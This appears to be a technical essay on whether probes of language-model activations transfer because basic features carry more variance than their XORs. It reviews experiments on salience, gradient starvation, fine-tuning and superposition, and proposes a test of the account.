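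Wadia and colleagues showed that, for linear least squares, Newton's method, which corrects each step for the curvature of the loss, is equivalent to gradient descent on whitened data. The optimiser can therefore remove the advantage of salient features even if no one rescales the activations. A partial correction, which equalises the largest components but keeps the smaller ones in order of size, did less harm than the full correction, and at some strengths it gave a lower loss on new images than gradient descent.

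These experiments support the general premise that learners use differences in scale. They don't test the claim about XORs, because the new images came from the same distribution as the training images and no feature changed from constant to varying.

### Changing salience through training

A researcher can also change how salient a feature becomes in the first place. Lampinen and colleagues did this with the small networks described earlier. When those networks learned an easy feature and a hard one together, the easy feature took up about ten times as much variance.

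Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance between the easy and hard features. The hard feature had more variance until training on the easy one began, but the easy one soon overtook it. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, since the networks learned it first anyway. The order of learning therefore explains part of the gap. The rest seems to come from the several ways a network can store a hard feature, since the gap closed when the variance due to those was added to the variance due to the feature itself.

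A feature's share of the variance also depends on the other features the network has to learn. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on four features at a time, drawn from five levels of difficulty. Each additional easy feature reduced the share of the others, while each additional hard feature increased the share of the simpler ones. XOR, a feature of intermediate difficulty, increased the share of simpler features and reduced that of features at least as hard. Some of the reduction occurs because every new feature adds to the total variance, but that can't explain the increases.

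Making a feature rarer in the training data also lowered its variance, though part of this effect follows from the definition of variance.

Of the manipulations tested, only dropout reversed the gap in the features' own variance at the end of training. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, to stop a network from depending too heavily on any of them. Without it, the easy feature dominated under every optimiser tested. With moderate dropout, the hard feature ended up with slightly more variance in networks trained with Adam, but the easy feature still had more in networks trained with plain gradient descent. The reversal with Adam came late, as the easy feature still had more variance when the network was already 90–95% accurate on the hard one.

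Lampinen and colleagues didn't see this reversal in their small transformers, whose biases stayed fairly consistent at every level of dropout. Training on complex tasks usually stops before full convergence, so they expect the resulting models to resemble the small networks at earlier stages of training. Dropout is therefore unlikely to make XORs more salient than basic features in a language model.

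None of these experiments tested whether a probe transfers, but the dropout networks would be well suited to such a test. Networks trained with Adam and with plain gradient descent can compute the same two features almost perfectly but differ in which feature has more variance. A scale-sensitive probe trained on inputs where the two features always agree, then tested where they disagree, should follow the easy feature in one network and the hard feature in the other. Noise could also differ between the networks, so an LDA probe would be a useful comparison.

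### Removing the strongest components

The simplest way to change salience after training is to delete principal components. Lampinen and colleagues could preserve the easy feature with two components but needed at least four for the hard one. When they instead deleted the strongest components first, accuracy fell after fewer deletions on the easy feature than on the hard one, because the strongest components carried the easy feature and not the hard one.

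In the plots, the hard feature already separates along the third component when the network has learned one easy feature. This seems to conflict with the finding that accuracy requires four components. It may be because accuracy was measured with the network's own output layer, which was trained on the complete activations. That layer can need more components to use a feature than are needed to see the feature in a plot.

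Researchers could do the same manipulation on Marks's activations and also measure transfer. In his data, "not" appeared along the first component, the speaker's name along the third, and their XOR from about the sixth onward. Suppose they train a probe for the name on plain statements and test it on negated ones. If they keep only the first five components of the balanced data, the probe can hardly use the XOR and should transfer well. If they delete those five instead, the name loses most of its advantage in variance over the XOR, and accuracy on negated statements should fall more than accuracy on new plain statements.

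However, deleting a component removes everything that varies along it, and deletion can't show whether transfer declines gradually as variance falls or collapses at some point.

### Removing a distracting XOR from a language model

Laurito and colleagues came closest to changing an XOR's salience in a language model. They wanted to fix unsupervised methods such as CCS, which had detected a random last word, "banana" or "shed", instead of the sentiment of a film review. The misleading signal is an interaction between that word and the answer word, "positive" or "negative". Their method, Cluster-Norm, removes this signal before the probe is trained.

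For each review, Cluster-Norm averages the activations for the positive-answer and negative-answer texts. The average cancels everything that reverses with the answer word, including whether the answer is correct, but keeps the effect of the random word. An algorithm then sorts the averages into clusters without a preset number of clusters. Within each cluster, the method normalises the activations for the positive and negative texts separately. If one cluster contains the "banana" texts and another the "shed" texts, the random word is constant within each, so its interaction with the answer word only shifts the averages of the positive and negative groups. Subtracting those averages removes that interaction but keeps the one between the review's sentiment and the answer word, which represents whether the answer is correct.

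The results below are for Mistral-7B. The PCA method classifies answers by the first principal component of the difference between the two texts.

| Task | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster-Norm | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, random last word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| | PCA | 51% | 81% | |
| Sentiment, Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
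| | PCA | 68% | 69% | |
| True and false claims, no distractor | CCS | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| | PCA | 66% | 66% | |

The random-word results fit the variance account well. The first principal component separated the texts by random word before Cluster-Norm was applied, and it separated them by sentiment afterwards. Laurito and colleagues evaluated the probes with ordinary normalisation, so the distracting interaction was still present in the test activations. The improvement must therefore come from a change in what the probes learned. The last two rows are a control, because Cluster-Norm brought no improvement where there was no distractor to remove.

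Alice's opinion is a harder case. Cluster-Norm improved CCS but hardly improved PCA, which depends on variance more directly. With ordinary normalisation, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B were at chance on the sentiment, but only a few followed Alice's opinion. Something else must have caused many of the failures, so the improvement in CCS can't be attributed specifically to removing the XOR with her opinion. Across six models, Cluster-Norm tended to help, and it helped somewhat even without Alice's opinion in the prompt. On Phi-2 it made the results worse.

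The clustering step is also risky because the average of the two texts keeps the review's sentiment, which doesn't depend on the answer word. If the clusters followed sentiment instead of the random word, normalising within them would remove correctness. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the averages containing no information related to the knowledge they want to find. With "banana" and "shed", the random word was apparently prominent enough to determine the clusters.

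Laurito and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which Alice avoids the answer "company" because she dislikes capitalism. Farquhar and colleagues had found CCS probes that followed her answers in Chinchilla, but in Mistral-7B the probes remained accurate on texts about companies with ordinary normalisation. The first principal component also separated the texts by the correct choice. Laurito and colleagues suggest that Alice's bias was less salient because Mistral-7B is much smaller than Chinchilla.

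When the prompt included Alice's biased examples, Mistral-7B's accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39%. Her bias strongly affected the model's answers, yet no probe at layer 24 detected it. A feature can therefore be useful to a model without being among the most salient at the layer a researcher examines. This is a problem for the idea that models make useful XORs salient.

Cluster-Norm is a limited test of the variance account. It removes an interaction entirely instead of varying its size, and both competing features are XORs. It also divides by the standard deviation within each cluster, which changes the scale of everything else.

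### An experiment that could refute the account

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that rescales an XOR direction in a language model and measures transfer. Marks's statements about cities would be a good basis for such a study.

**Data.** Every statement should appear once with "Alice:" and once with "Bob:", so that the speaker is independent of everything else about the sentence, which gives about 6,000 activations. The researcher would divide the cities into three groups, one for estimating directions, one for training probes and one for testing them, with all statements about a city in the same group. Each group should have as many true as false statements about each country. Otherwise, the splitting problem that pushed some of Marks's accuracies below 50% could be mistaken for the reversal the account predicts.

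Each group has about 2,000 activations, too few for LDA in 5,120 dimensions. The researcher would therefore reduce the activations to about 200 dimensions before any rescaling, keeping the strongest components and the estimated effects of the features and their interactions. The researcher should choose these dimensions using only the first group of cities.

**Rescaling.** With truth as a and the speaker as b, the first group gives estimates of u and w. These may not be perpendicular, and stretching along w would then also stretch part of u. If that part is at least as long as w, no amount of stretching would reverse the mean-difference probe's order. It is better to stretch along e, the direction of the part of w that is perpendicular to u, because this leaves u unchanged. The mean-difference probe should reach chance at

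c = √(|u|² − w₁²) / w₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the lengths of w along u and along e. The researcher can calculate this factor before training a single probe.

If an XOR has very little variance, noise will distort its estimated direction. If an XOR accounts for 0.1% of the variance and its direction is estimated from 2,000 independent activations, the estimate would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the true direction. Here the same city appears under both names, which should cancel much of the noise. Comparing estimates from two halves of the first group would show whether the remaining noise is large enough to matter.

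The truth probe that already works across speakers should get worse as the XOR of truth and speaker becomes more salient. The probe trained on plain statements should start working on negated ones as the XOR of truth and negation becomes less salient, with u and w re-estimated for that pair. The second test is more persuasive because almost any disturbance could make a working probe worse, but few would make a failing one work.

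The comparison needs a mean-difference probe, ridge regression with several penalties, LDA, and logistic regression trained on small and large numbers of statements. AUROC is a better measure than accuracy because stretching can also move the threshold when the effect of b overlaps with e.

**Controls.** Three changes should produce no reversal:

- stretching a random direction that has the same variance as e;
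- stretching the XOR of speaker and negation, which doesn't involve truth;
- stretching the XOR of truth and speaker when the training data include both speakers equally.

Any loss in these cases would come from added noise or from ordinary errors in fitting the probe.

The mean-difference probe can't refute the account, because its ranking must reverse algebraically when w becomes longer than u. If it doesn't reverse near the calculated factor, the estimates are wrong. Logistic regression, which Marks used, gives the informative results. Suppose this probe has fewer training statements than dimensions, and the XOR of truth and speaker has as much signal variance as truth. If the probe still ranks Bob's statements almost as well as new statements by Alice, greater variance can't be the reason it transfers.

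If transfer fails only after a tenfold stretch, the basic feature's natural lead gives the probe a wide margin, but if it fails after a 10% stretch, the successful transfer was close to failing. LDA should also be tested before any rescaling. If it transfers from Alice to Bob as well as the other probes do, the XOR must be weak relative to its own noise, which would be enough to explain the transfer without the difference in variance.

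## Do later layers also default to high-variance features?

The model's later layers and any classifier trained on top read the same activations as a probe. They learn high-variance features sooner than low-variance ones. Whether they also rely more on high-variance features after training depends on whether the features compete to predict the same output.

### Why high-variance features come first

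Suppose a layer outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, and the correct output depends on two unrelated features. Gradient descent starts with small weights and changes each one in proportion to its input times the current error. If a feature moves the activation by ±α, its weight changes in proportion to α, and the output then changes by α times the weight change. Each step's effect on the output is therefore proportional to α², the feature's variance v.

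For a loss of half the squared error and a step size of η, each step closes a fraction ηv of the gap between the weight and its final value. After t steps from a weight of zero, the progress is

1 − (1 − ηv)^t.

With η = 0.1, a feature with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long to learn:

| Steps | Progress, v = 1 | Progress, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
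| 22 | 90% | 20% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 63% |
| 230 | over 99.999% | 90% |

A larger step size makes both weights converge faster, but training diverges once ηv exceeds 2, so the feature with the most variance limits the step size for all the others. Given enough steps, both weights still reach their final values, but the high-variance feature's weight gets there sooner.

### When two features predict the same output

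The higher-variance feature keeps its head start permanently when two features always agree in training, as a and its XOR with b do when b never changes. Either feature could predict the label alone, and both weights respond to the same error, so their contributions to the output grow in proportion to the features' variances, as in a mean-difference probe. If a has variance 1 and the XOR has variance 0.1, the XOR supplies one eleventh of the output throughout training. Once the error reaches zero, neither weight changes again. If the XOR had been the only input, it would eventually have supplied the whole output.

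With two trained layers, the XOR's contribution depends on how the layers are connected. In a fully connected linear network with tiny starting weights, the XOR still supplies 9%. If each feature has its own path, the two weights on a path speed up each other's growth, which widens the gap between the stronger and weaker features. When the product of the weights on each path starts at 0.01, the XOR ends up supplying only 1.4%.

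During pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, later layers rarely get data on which a basic feature and its XOR with another feature always agree. The text includes plain and negated sentences and many different speakers, so an XOR with negation or with the speaker soon stops agreeing with the basic feature. Variance therefore isn't needed to explain why those layers use the basic feature. Variance matters more when someone trains a new layer, or retrains the old ones, on narrow data.

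### Gradient starvation

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, features can also compete even if they don't always agree. The gradient from an example is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. For a yes/no question, that probability starts at 50%. Once a strong feature adds 3 to the score of the right answer, it falls to 4.7%, so a weak feature learns from that example at about a tenth of the original speed.

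*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki et al., 2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its analysis, the stronger feature was the one that appeared in more training examples. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) gave a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first would lower the trained network's response to the second. It proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when the training examples partly mix the two. The proof covers yes/no classification by very wide networks, whose outputs are nearly linear in their weights.

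For a linear classifier on centred activations, the "features" in this theorem are principal components, and their squared strength is proportional to their variance. The theorem therefore applies quite directly to a new layer on top of frozen activations. However, a principal component may not match any feature a person would name. When b is constant, a and the XOR also lie along a single component.

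Pezeshki and colleagues also demonstrated starvation on two classes of points in a plane, separated by a curved boundary. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units used only the horizontal position, even though also using the vertical position would have left a wider margin. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and Adam didn't help.

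Their remedy penalises large outputs instead of large weights, which leaves some error for weaker features to reduce. They tested it by training a network to sort images of digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The colour of the digit matched the label in 80–90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training reached 24% accuracy on the test images, and the penalty raised this to 68%. The penalised network still used colour, since both networks scored 9% on images that showed only colour, but it had also learned the shapes.

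This experiment is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour predicted more than that in training, so a network that preferred colour was using the better predictor. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned every method on the test images, and they present the results only as a sign that the penalty gives some control over which features a network learns.

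Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that starvation may also prevent overfitting by keeping a network from learning weaker features that happen to fit the training data. In Marks's transfer from Alice to Bob, the XOR is both weaker and misleading, so starving it would help. A penalty that helps a network learn weak features could make this kind of transfer worse.

### Classifiers on top of a trained network

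Lampinen and colleagues tested whether new classifiers rely more on high-variance or low-variance features. They froze their original networks, in which the easy feature had far more variance than the hard one, and trained linear and nonlinear classifiers on the activations to predict a new label. Both features predicted this label equally well, with an accuracy that varied across datasets. To see which feature each classifier relied on, they tested it on data where the two were uncorrelated and only one predicted the label.

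When both features were poor predictors, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As both became better predictors, the classifiers relied more and more on the easy feature. Linear and nonlinear classifiers gave similar results.

Learning speed can explain this pattern. Suppose each feature matches the label with probability p, and the two features are independent given the label. The correlation between them is then (2p − 1)², which is 0.04 at p = 0.6, 0.64 at p = 0.9 and 0.96 at p = 0.99. Poor predictors are nearly uncorrelated, so each corrects errors that the other can't, whereas good predictors mostly agree, so whichever the classifier learns first leaves little error for the other to correct.

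A linear classifier trained with squared loss on features with variances of 1 and 0.1 eventually comes to rely on both equally, as long as p is below 1. But this takes almost twice as long at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.6, and about fourteen times as long at p = 0.99. A classifier trained long enough to balance the features at p = 0.6 can still strongly favour the high-variance one at p = 0.99.

Lampinen and colleagues didn't isolate variance in this experiment, so other properties of the features may have contributed to the result. For example, hard features depended on fewer of the network's units. The hard feature was also unrelated to the easy one, whereas Marks's XORs are made from the basic features they compete with.

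Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the preference for high-variance features could build up within a single network, because each layer would favour whatever the previous layer represented strongly. In their image experiments, the feature learned first did not always account for the most variance. One type of network learned colour before shape, but shape ended up accounting for more of the variance.

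### Fine-tuned language models

The closest equivalent in language models is fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) studied which of two competing features a model adopts. In one of its 20 tasks, the model had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. The correct rule was that the verb agrees with its subject, but in most of the training data the model could succeed by checking whether the noun just before the verb was singular. The researchers added counterexamples, in which that noun was singular but the sentence was ungrammatical, until the model used the correct rule almost perfectly.

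They expected the model to need fewer counterexamples when the correct feature was easier to extract than the misleading one. They measured extractability by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs. Description length is low if a classifier quickly learns to detect the feature accurately.

The results supported the prediction. The easier the correct feature was to extract relative to the misleading one, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the correct feature was the easier one, T5 used it without any counterexamples.

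Extractability isn't the same as variance, though. Lovering and colleagues measured it by training the whole model to detect each feature, not by training a classifier on frozen activations, so the measure is close to the fine-tuning it predicts. Their results show that models adopt the features they learn quickly, but greater variance is only one possible reason a model learns a feature quickly. Lovering and colleagues also say they haven't established that extractability causes the preference.

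Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-2 with rewards instead of labels. The model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone if a certain feature was present and in a negative tone otherwise. When a misleading feature always accompanied the correct one in training, the model earned more reward on prompts that separated the two if the correct feature was relatively easy to extract. They discarded runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature. They used the same measure as Lovering and colleagues, so their result doesn't isolate variance either.

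Models can also learn from examples in a prompt without changing any weights, so the argument from gradient descent doesn't directly apply to this kind of learning. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* that extractability doesn't carry over easily to this setting.

Mehri and Schütze used a measure more closely related to variance. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), they took 70 relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced the answers with random words, for example "crab" for Europe. They fine-tuned eleven models on some of the places and tested whether the models gave the correct replacement word for others. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a probe could read the original answer from the first 16 principal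 components of the activations.

Within each model, the probe's accuracy correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well the new relation generalized, and still at 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for several other factors, including how well the model recalled the original facts. A relation that a model stores only in lower-variance components would score badly on the probe, so the result suggests that fine-tuning builds mainly on high-variance directions. But some of the low-scoring relations may not be linearly readable from any component. The experiment also has no competing features, so it can't show which of two features a model would use.

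Experiments that change the activations directly give stronger evidence that activations affect later learning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about distances and other relations between cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one to calculate angles between cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested it on mixtures of the two. The transformers had similar losses at the end of pretraining, but their accuracy on the mixtures ranged from 7% to 50%.

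Yang and Park next trained two of the worst models to match the activations that one of the best produced after the fifth of its six layers. After fine-tuning, these models reached 27–28% on the mixtures, compared with about 7% when they had learned to match the better model's outputs. Matching activations in deep layers also improved generalization in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. These experiments changed the whole arrangement of the activations, so they don't show that variance caused the improvements.

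Results about frozen activations may not apply to fine-tuning. In Yang and Park's experiments, models with poor activations still learned the training task because fine-tuning changed those activations. When Yang and Park added a penalty that discouraged such changes, the models could no longer learn the task well. In ordinary fine-tuning, a feature that starts with low variance may not stay that way.

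### How a trained layer uses a low-variance feature

The easy and hard features in Lampinen and colleagues' original network didn't compete, because each had its own output. Learning the easy feature didn't reduce the error on the hard one, so the network kept training until it had learned both.

Lampinen and colleagues changed the network's activations to show that it used both features. For each feature, they subtracted the average activation without the feature from the average with it, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. Shifting activations along the easy feature's direction reversed the easy answer for every test input without changing any hard answers. Shifting them along the hard feature's direction reversed only the hard answers, unless the shift was extremely large.

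The hard feature needed the smaller shift because its two groups are only about a third as far apart. The output layer can compensate with weights about three times as large. The output layer also has to cancel out the easy feature, because even the units that carried the most information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one.

A later layer can make full use of a low-variance feature and still be more vulnerable to noise, because larger weights amplify the noise along with the feature. Suppose the groups lie one unit either side of the midpoint for the easy feature and 0.32 units either side for the hard one. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each direction then makes the answer wrong 0.6% of the time for the easy feature and 21% of the time for the hard one.

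A feature's variance is therefore a poor guide to its importance, as Lampinen and colleagues argue in *Representation biases*. How easily a probe can read a feature is also an imperfect guide. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) examined methods meant to stop language models from relying on misleading cues, such as whether two sentences share many words. It found that these methods made the cues easier to extract from the models' representations.

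### Do language models use the XORs that probes find?

Marks's probes show that LLaMA-2-13B's activations contain the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not", but they don't show whether any later layer uses it. A later layer could read the XOR despite its low variance by using larger weights. The interventions by Doan and colleagues on negations and by Arora and colleagues on months provide conflicting evidence, and neither involved XORs of unrelated features.

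Shifting activations, as Lampinen and colleagues did, is harder to interpret for an XOR. Their two features were independent, so reversing one gave a combination that occurs in real inputs. But a and b determine their XOR. When both hold, the average activation is m + u + v + w, and reversing only the XOR gives m + u + v − w, which isn't the average for any of the four combinations of a and b. If the output changes, the model may be reacting to an unnatural activation rather than using the XOR.

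Removing the XOR is again the safer test, since it moves each activation only half as far as flipping the XOR's sign would. A researcher could subtract ab·w from every activation and compare the change in the model's next-token predictions with the change from removing an equally large component in a random direction. A large difference would be good evidence that the model uses the XOR, but a small one would be harder to interpret, because a later layer could recompute the XOR from a and b, which are still in the activations.

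## Is variance the cause, or a by-product of how XORs arise?

Probes and newly trained layers tend to favour whatever varies most, but that doesn't explain why basic features vary more than XORs, which Marks called the big question for the salience account. If XOR directions have low variance because of how they arise, the low variance is a by-product, and other effects of the same origin could also help probes transfer. Marks and his commenters considered three kinds of explanation: XORs arise by accident, they are useful, or the model encodes which features are basic.

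### XORs as accidents

Hoagy, one of the commenters, doubted that models compute XORs as such. He proposed that a model computes feature a slightly differently when feature b is present. For example, an attention head, which copies information between tokens, might carry both features and contribute less to a when it also carries b.

Any such difference is an interaction, which a probe can read as the XOR if it is consistent enough. Hoagy's proposal assumes that the difference is slight, so it implies that the XOR has low variance. If w is a tenth as long as u, for example, the XOR has 1% of a's variance. Hoagy added that finding low salience would provide little support for his proposal, because low salience would also be expected of XORs that serve a function in the model.

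Marks thought a different accidental origin was most likely. Tracking many specific combinations is useful to a model, such as a first name and a surname that together identify a famous person. If many of these real features correlate weakly with ab, a probe can detect ab by adding up their signals. This explanation also predicts low variance, and because it requires training, it fits the failure to find the XOR in the shuffled network. But Marks found it surprising that such weak signals would add up to near-perfect accuracy for features as arbitrary as "Alice" and "not".

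Theory suggests that XORs need much less than this. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a layer of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise. They proved that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of inputs if the weights are random, the layer is wide enough and few inputs are active at once. For each pair, the readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights from the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the rest. Since the AND of inputs a and b contains the product ab, which XOR also requires, the same layer makes XORs readable too. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's results. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, similarly conclude that a successful probe for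 AND may detect a function that random activations already provide.

Random weights aren't always enough to make XORs readable. Fabien Roger found readable XORs in his random networks only when the input repeated each feature many times. Those networks had ten ReLU layers with skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. He noted that features in transformers are often redundant, but perhaps not redundant enough to produce readable XORs this way.

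### How faint is an accidental XOR?

We can get a rough answer by looking at a single neuron. The approximation below is not from a published source, but we can check it against an exact count.

Suppose that a ReLU neuron adds up a, b and k other features, all independent, equally weighted and equally often +1 and −1. Let N be the sum of the k others. The output is

max(0, a + b + N) = (a + b + N)/2 + |a + b + N|/2.

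In the first term, a has an effect of ½ and there is no interaction. The second term is the same when a, b and N all change sign, so on average it adds nothing to the effect of a alone. It does contain an interaction, because the neuron's response bends at zero. If N is far from zero, the neuron is either off or responds linearly, so the effects of a and b just add. For even k, the interaction is half the probability that N is exactly zero.

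The ratio of the XOR's variance to a's is therefore the square of that probability. For large k, the probability is about √(2/(πk)), so the ratio is about 2/(πk), or 0.64/k.

| Other inputs (k) | XOR's variance relative to a's, exact | 0.64/k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 2 | 25% | 32% |
| 10 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.64% |

With no other inputs, the neuron computes AND, and the XOR and a have equal variance. With ten other inputs, the XOR has about 6% of a's variance. In the worked example with α = 1 and σ = 0.5, a mean-difference probe would be about 97% accurate after b changes if the XOR were that weak.

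The ratio stays the same in a layer of many such neurons whose weights have random signs. The effect of a on a neuron has the same sign as the neuron's weight from a, while the sign of the interaction is the product of the signs of the weights from a and b. These two patterns of signs are almost uncorrelated across neurons, so the XOR's direction is nearly perpendicular to a's.

Several features of real networks would change the estimate:

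- **Threshold.** A neuron that rarely fires interacts more strongly. With ten other inputs and a threshold of 3 instead of 0, the neuron fires on about a fifth of inputs and the ratio rises from 6% to 17%.
- **Narrow data.** If the other features are fixed, each neuron is stuck at one value of N. The few neurons with N at zero then interact fully, and across the layer the ratio is 14% at k = 10 and 4% at k = 100.
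- **Skip connections.** These carry a and b forward unchanged but add no new interaction, so they lower the ratio.
- **Unequal inputs.** The relevant k is the total variance of the other inputs divided by b's. A more salient b therefore produces a stronger XOR with a.

The last of these fits Marks's data. In his statements, "not" appeared in an earlier principal component than the speaker's name, so truth should interact more with negation than with the speaker. He saw a difference in that direction in transfer, although the XOR of truth and negation is also useful. One commenter, without doing the calculation, similarly predicted that highly salient features would form XORs with more features than less salient ones would.

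The estimate may also account for Roger's result. Suppose a probe on a layer of 1,000 neurons weights each neuron by the product of its weights from a and b. Its accuracy would be only about 51% if the input has 1,000 different features, because each neuron mixes so many, but about 99% if the input has ten features with 100 copies of each. Roger used ten layers, so these figures only indicate why redundancy matters. The shuffled version of LLaMA-2-13B may have failed for the same reason, if its neurons mixed too many distinct signals.

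The same layer reproduces the gradual decline in transfer that Marks described. Suppose a researcher trains a mean-difference probe for feature *a* while 100 other equally weighted features stay fixed. The probe then loses about 4% of its signal if one of those features changes, 17% if ten change, 48% if fifty change and 96% if all of them do. Each change switches some neurons on and others off, so the probe gradually loses the neurons it relied on.

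### Why XORs of many features should be fainter still

The number of possible XORs grows exponentially with the number of basic features. Shah's answer was a "decay postulate", which says that an accidental XOR should be weaker the more basic features it combines. A model might then have readable XORs of most pairs of features but few readable XORs of three or more. He thought most mechanisms that produce XORs by accident would lead to this decay.

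In a ReLU neuron whose threshold is one standard deviation above its average input, an XOR of two features has about 2.3/k of a basic feature's variance, and an XOR of three has about 2.3/k². At k = 100, these are 2.3% and 0.02%. If the threshold is at the average input instead, an XOR of three features has no variance.

A result from Hänni and colleagues suggests another reason for decay. They distinguish features that a plane can merely separate from features whose value a readout can recover on every input with a small error. Features of the first kind may not be usable in further computation, because even when two of them are separable, there may be no ReLU layer that makes their AND separable. A probe could therefore find a faint XOR that only just separates its two groups, even if later layers can't reliably use it to compute larger XORs.

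### A network trained to compute ANDs

The random layers show that XORs can exist without training. In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas asked what a network learns when it must compute many combinations with few neurons. The network had 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, with exactly three active at a time. It had to compute the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs, using one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons followed by a linear readout. Since most pairs have no active inputs, Newgas weighted the errors so that pairs with zero, one and two active inputs counted equally. He also used weight decay, which penalises large weights.

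In existing theoretical solutions, each neuron reads from only a few inputs, but in the trained network every neuron read from every input and contributed to every output. Each neuron's input weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25 with three quarters of them positive, and the two values seemed to be assigned to inputs at random.

For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. With a constant of 0.05 added, and ignoring the other inputs, their outputs are:

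| Active inputs | A: both weights positive | B1: only the first positive | B2: only the second positive | C: both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four columns are linearly independent, so a weighted sum of them can produce any yes/no function of the two inputs:

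- AND = 4A − 4B1 − 4B2 + 4C
- first input = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C
- XOR = (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C.

(The paper swaps B1 and B2 in the formula for the first input, which doesn't affect the size of the weights.) XOR can be read from the neurons that compute AND by changing only the readout, even though nobody trained the network to provide it.

The other inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons. In Newgas's approximate analysis, the variance of that noise grows with the square of the number of active inputs and is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. With ten or more active inputs, the network began to learn other solutions, especially when it had no more neurons than inputs. In one of these, it output roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs instead of computing their AND. The ReLU estimate also implies that interactions weaken as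 more inputs share each neuron.

It's uncertain whether language models learn this circuit. Shi and colleagues describe a related task in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. When researchers trained it on squared error, it handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. It shared neurons across all the inputs only when the researchers penalised large errors more heavily. So the loss function can determine whether a network shares neurons.

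But the XORs may not depend on the learned circuit. When Newgas froze the first layer at random weights and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern, and the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. He doesn't expect such tidy weights outside toy models. He suggests more generally that if a network stores sparse features in sufficiently random directions, a linear readout can recover any yes/no function of them with some error.

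### Readout weights and variance

Newgas predicted that probes would still transfer because XOR needs larger weights in these readouts. With each class treated as one unit, the weights have a length of 16.3 for XOR and 6.8 for a single input, which gives the ratio of 2.4 mentioned earlier.

In simple cases this is equivalent to the variance account, because recovering a feature that varies by ±γ takes a weight of 1/γ. The toy network roughly fits this rule. Its four classes make up about 56%, 19%, 19% and 6% of the neurons. Given the outputs in the table, the XOR has 12% of a single input's variance, which corresponds to weights 2.9 times as large. The actual ratio is 3.5 if the readouts above spread each class's weight evenly over its neurons. It is higher than 2.9 because the XOR readout relies heavily on C, the smallest class.

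Newgas didn't train a probe with one input fixed, but the table also shows what would happen. A mean-difference probe for the first input, trained where the second is absent, would keep 87% of the separation between its two groups when the second is present. The XOR isn't strong enough to reverse the groups' order, so the probe would still rank them correctly, although its threshold may need adjusting.

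The two accounts differ in three cases, one of which is when directions overlap. If an XOR direction is only 30 degrees from a direction that the probe must not respond to, only half of its length is usable, so the weight needed to read it doubles to 2/γ. A feature with high variance can therefore still need a large weight.

They can also differ on penalties. Newgas mentions a reversal under a penalty on absolute weights, but it occurs only for some proportions of positive weights. The weights he lists don't show it, since their absolute values add up to 26.7 for XOR and 13.3 for a single input. He holds that one direction will be favoured in any case, but a probe that favours the XOR should transfer badly. On his argument, then, transfer should succeed only where reading out the XOR incurs the larger penalty.

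The third difference concerns what a probe has to do. Newgas compares how difficult two pure readouts are, each of which works for all four combinations of the inputs. When b is constant in training, a probe instead learns a mixture of a and the XOR. The variance formula predicts how much accuracy that mixture loses, while comparing pure readouts shows only which one a probe is likely to favor.

### XORs that earn their place

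Shah also thought that training might lead a model to compute some XORs because they help with later computation. Basic features would still be more salient, because they usually do more to lower the loss and the model would devote more of its resources to them. For example, weight decay penalizes large weights, so a model would produce large activations only for features that lower the loss enough to outweigh the penalty.

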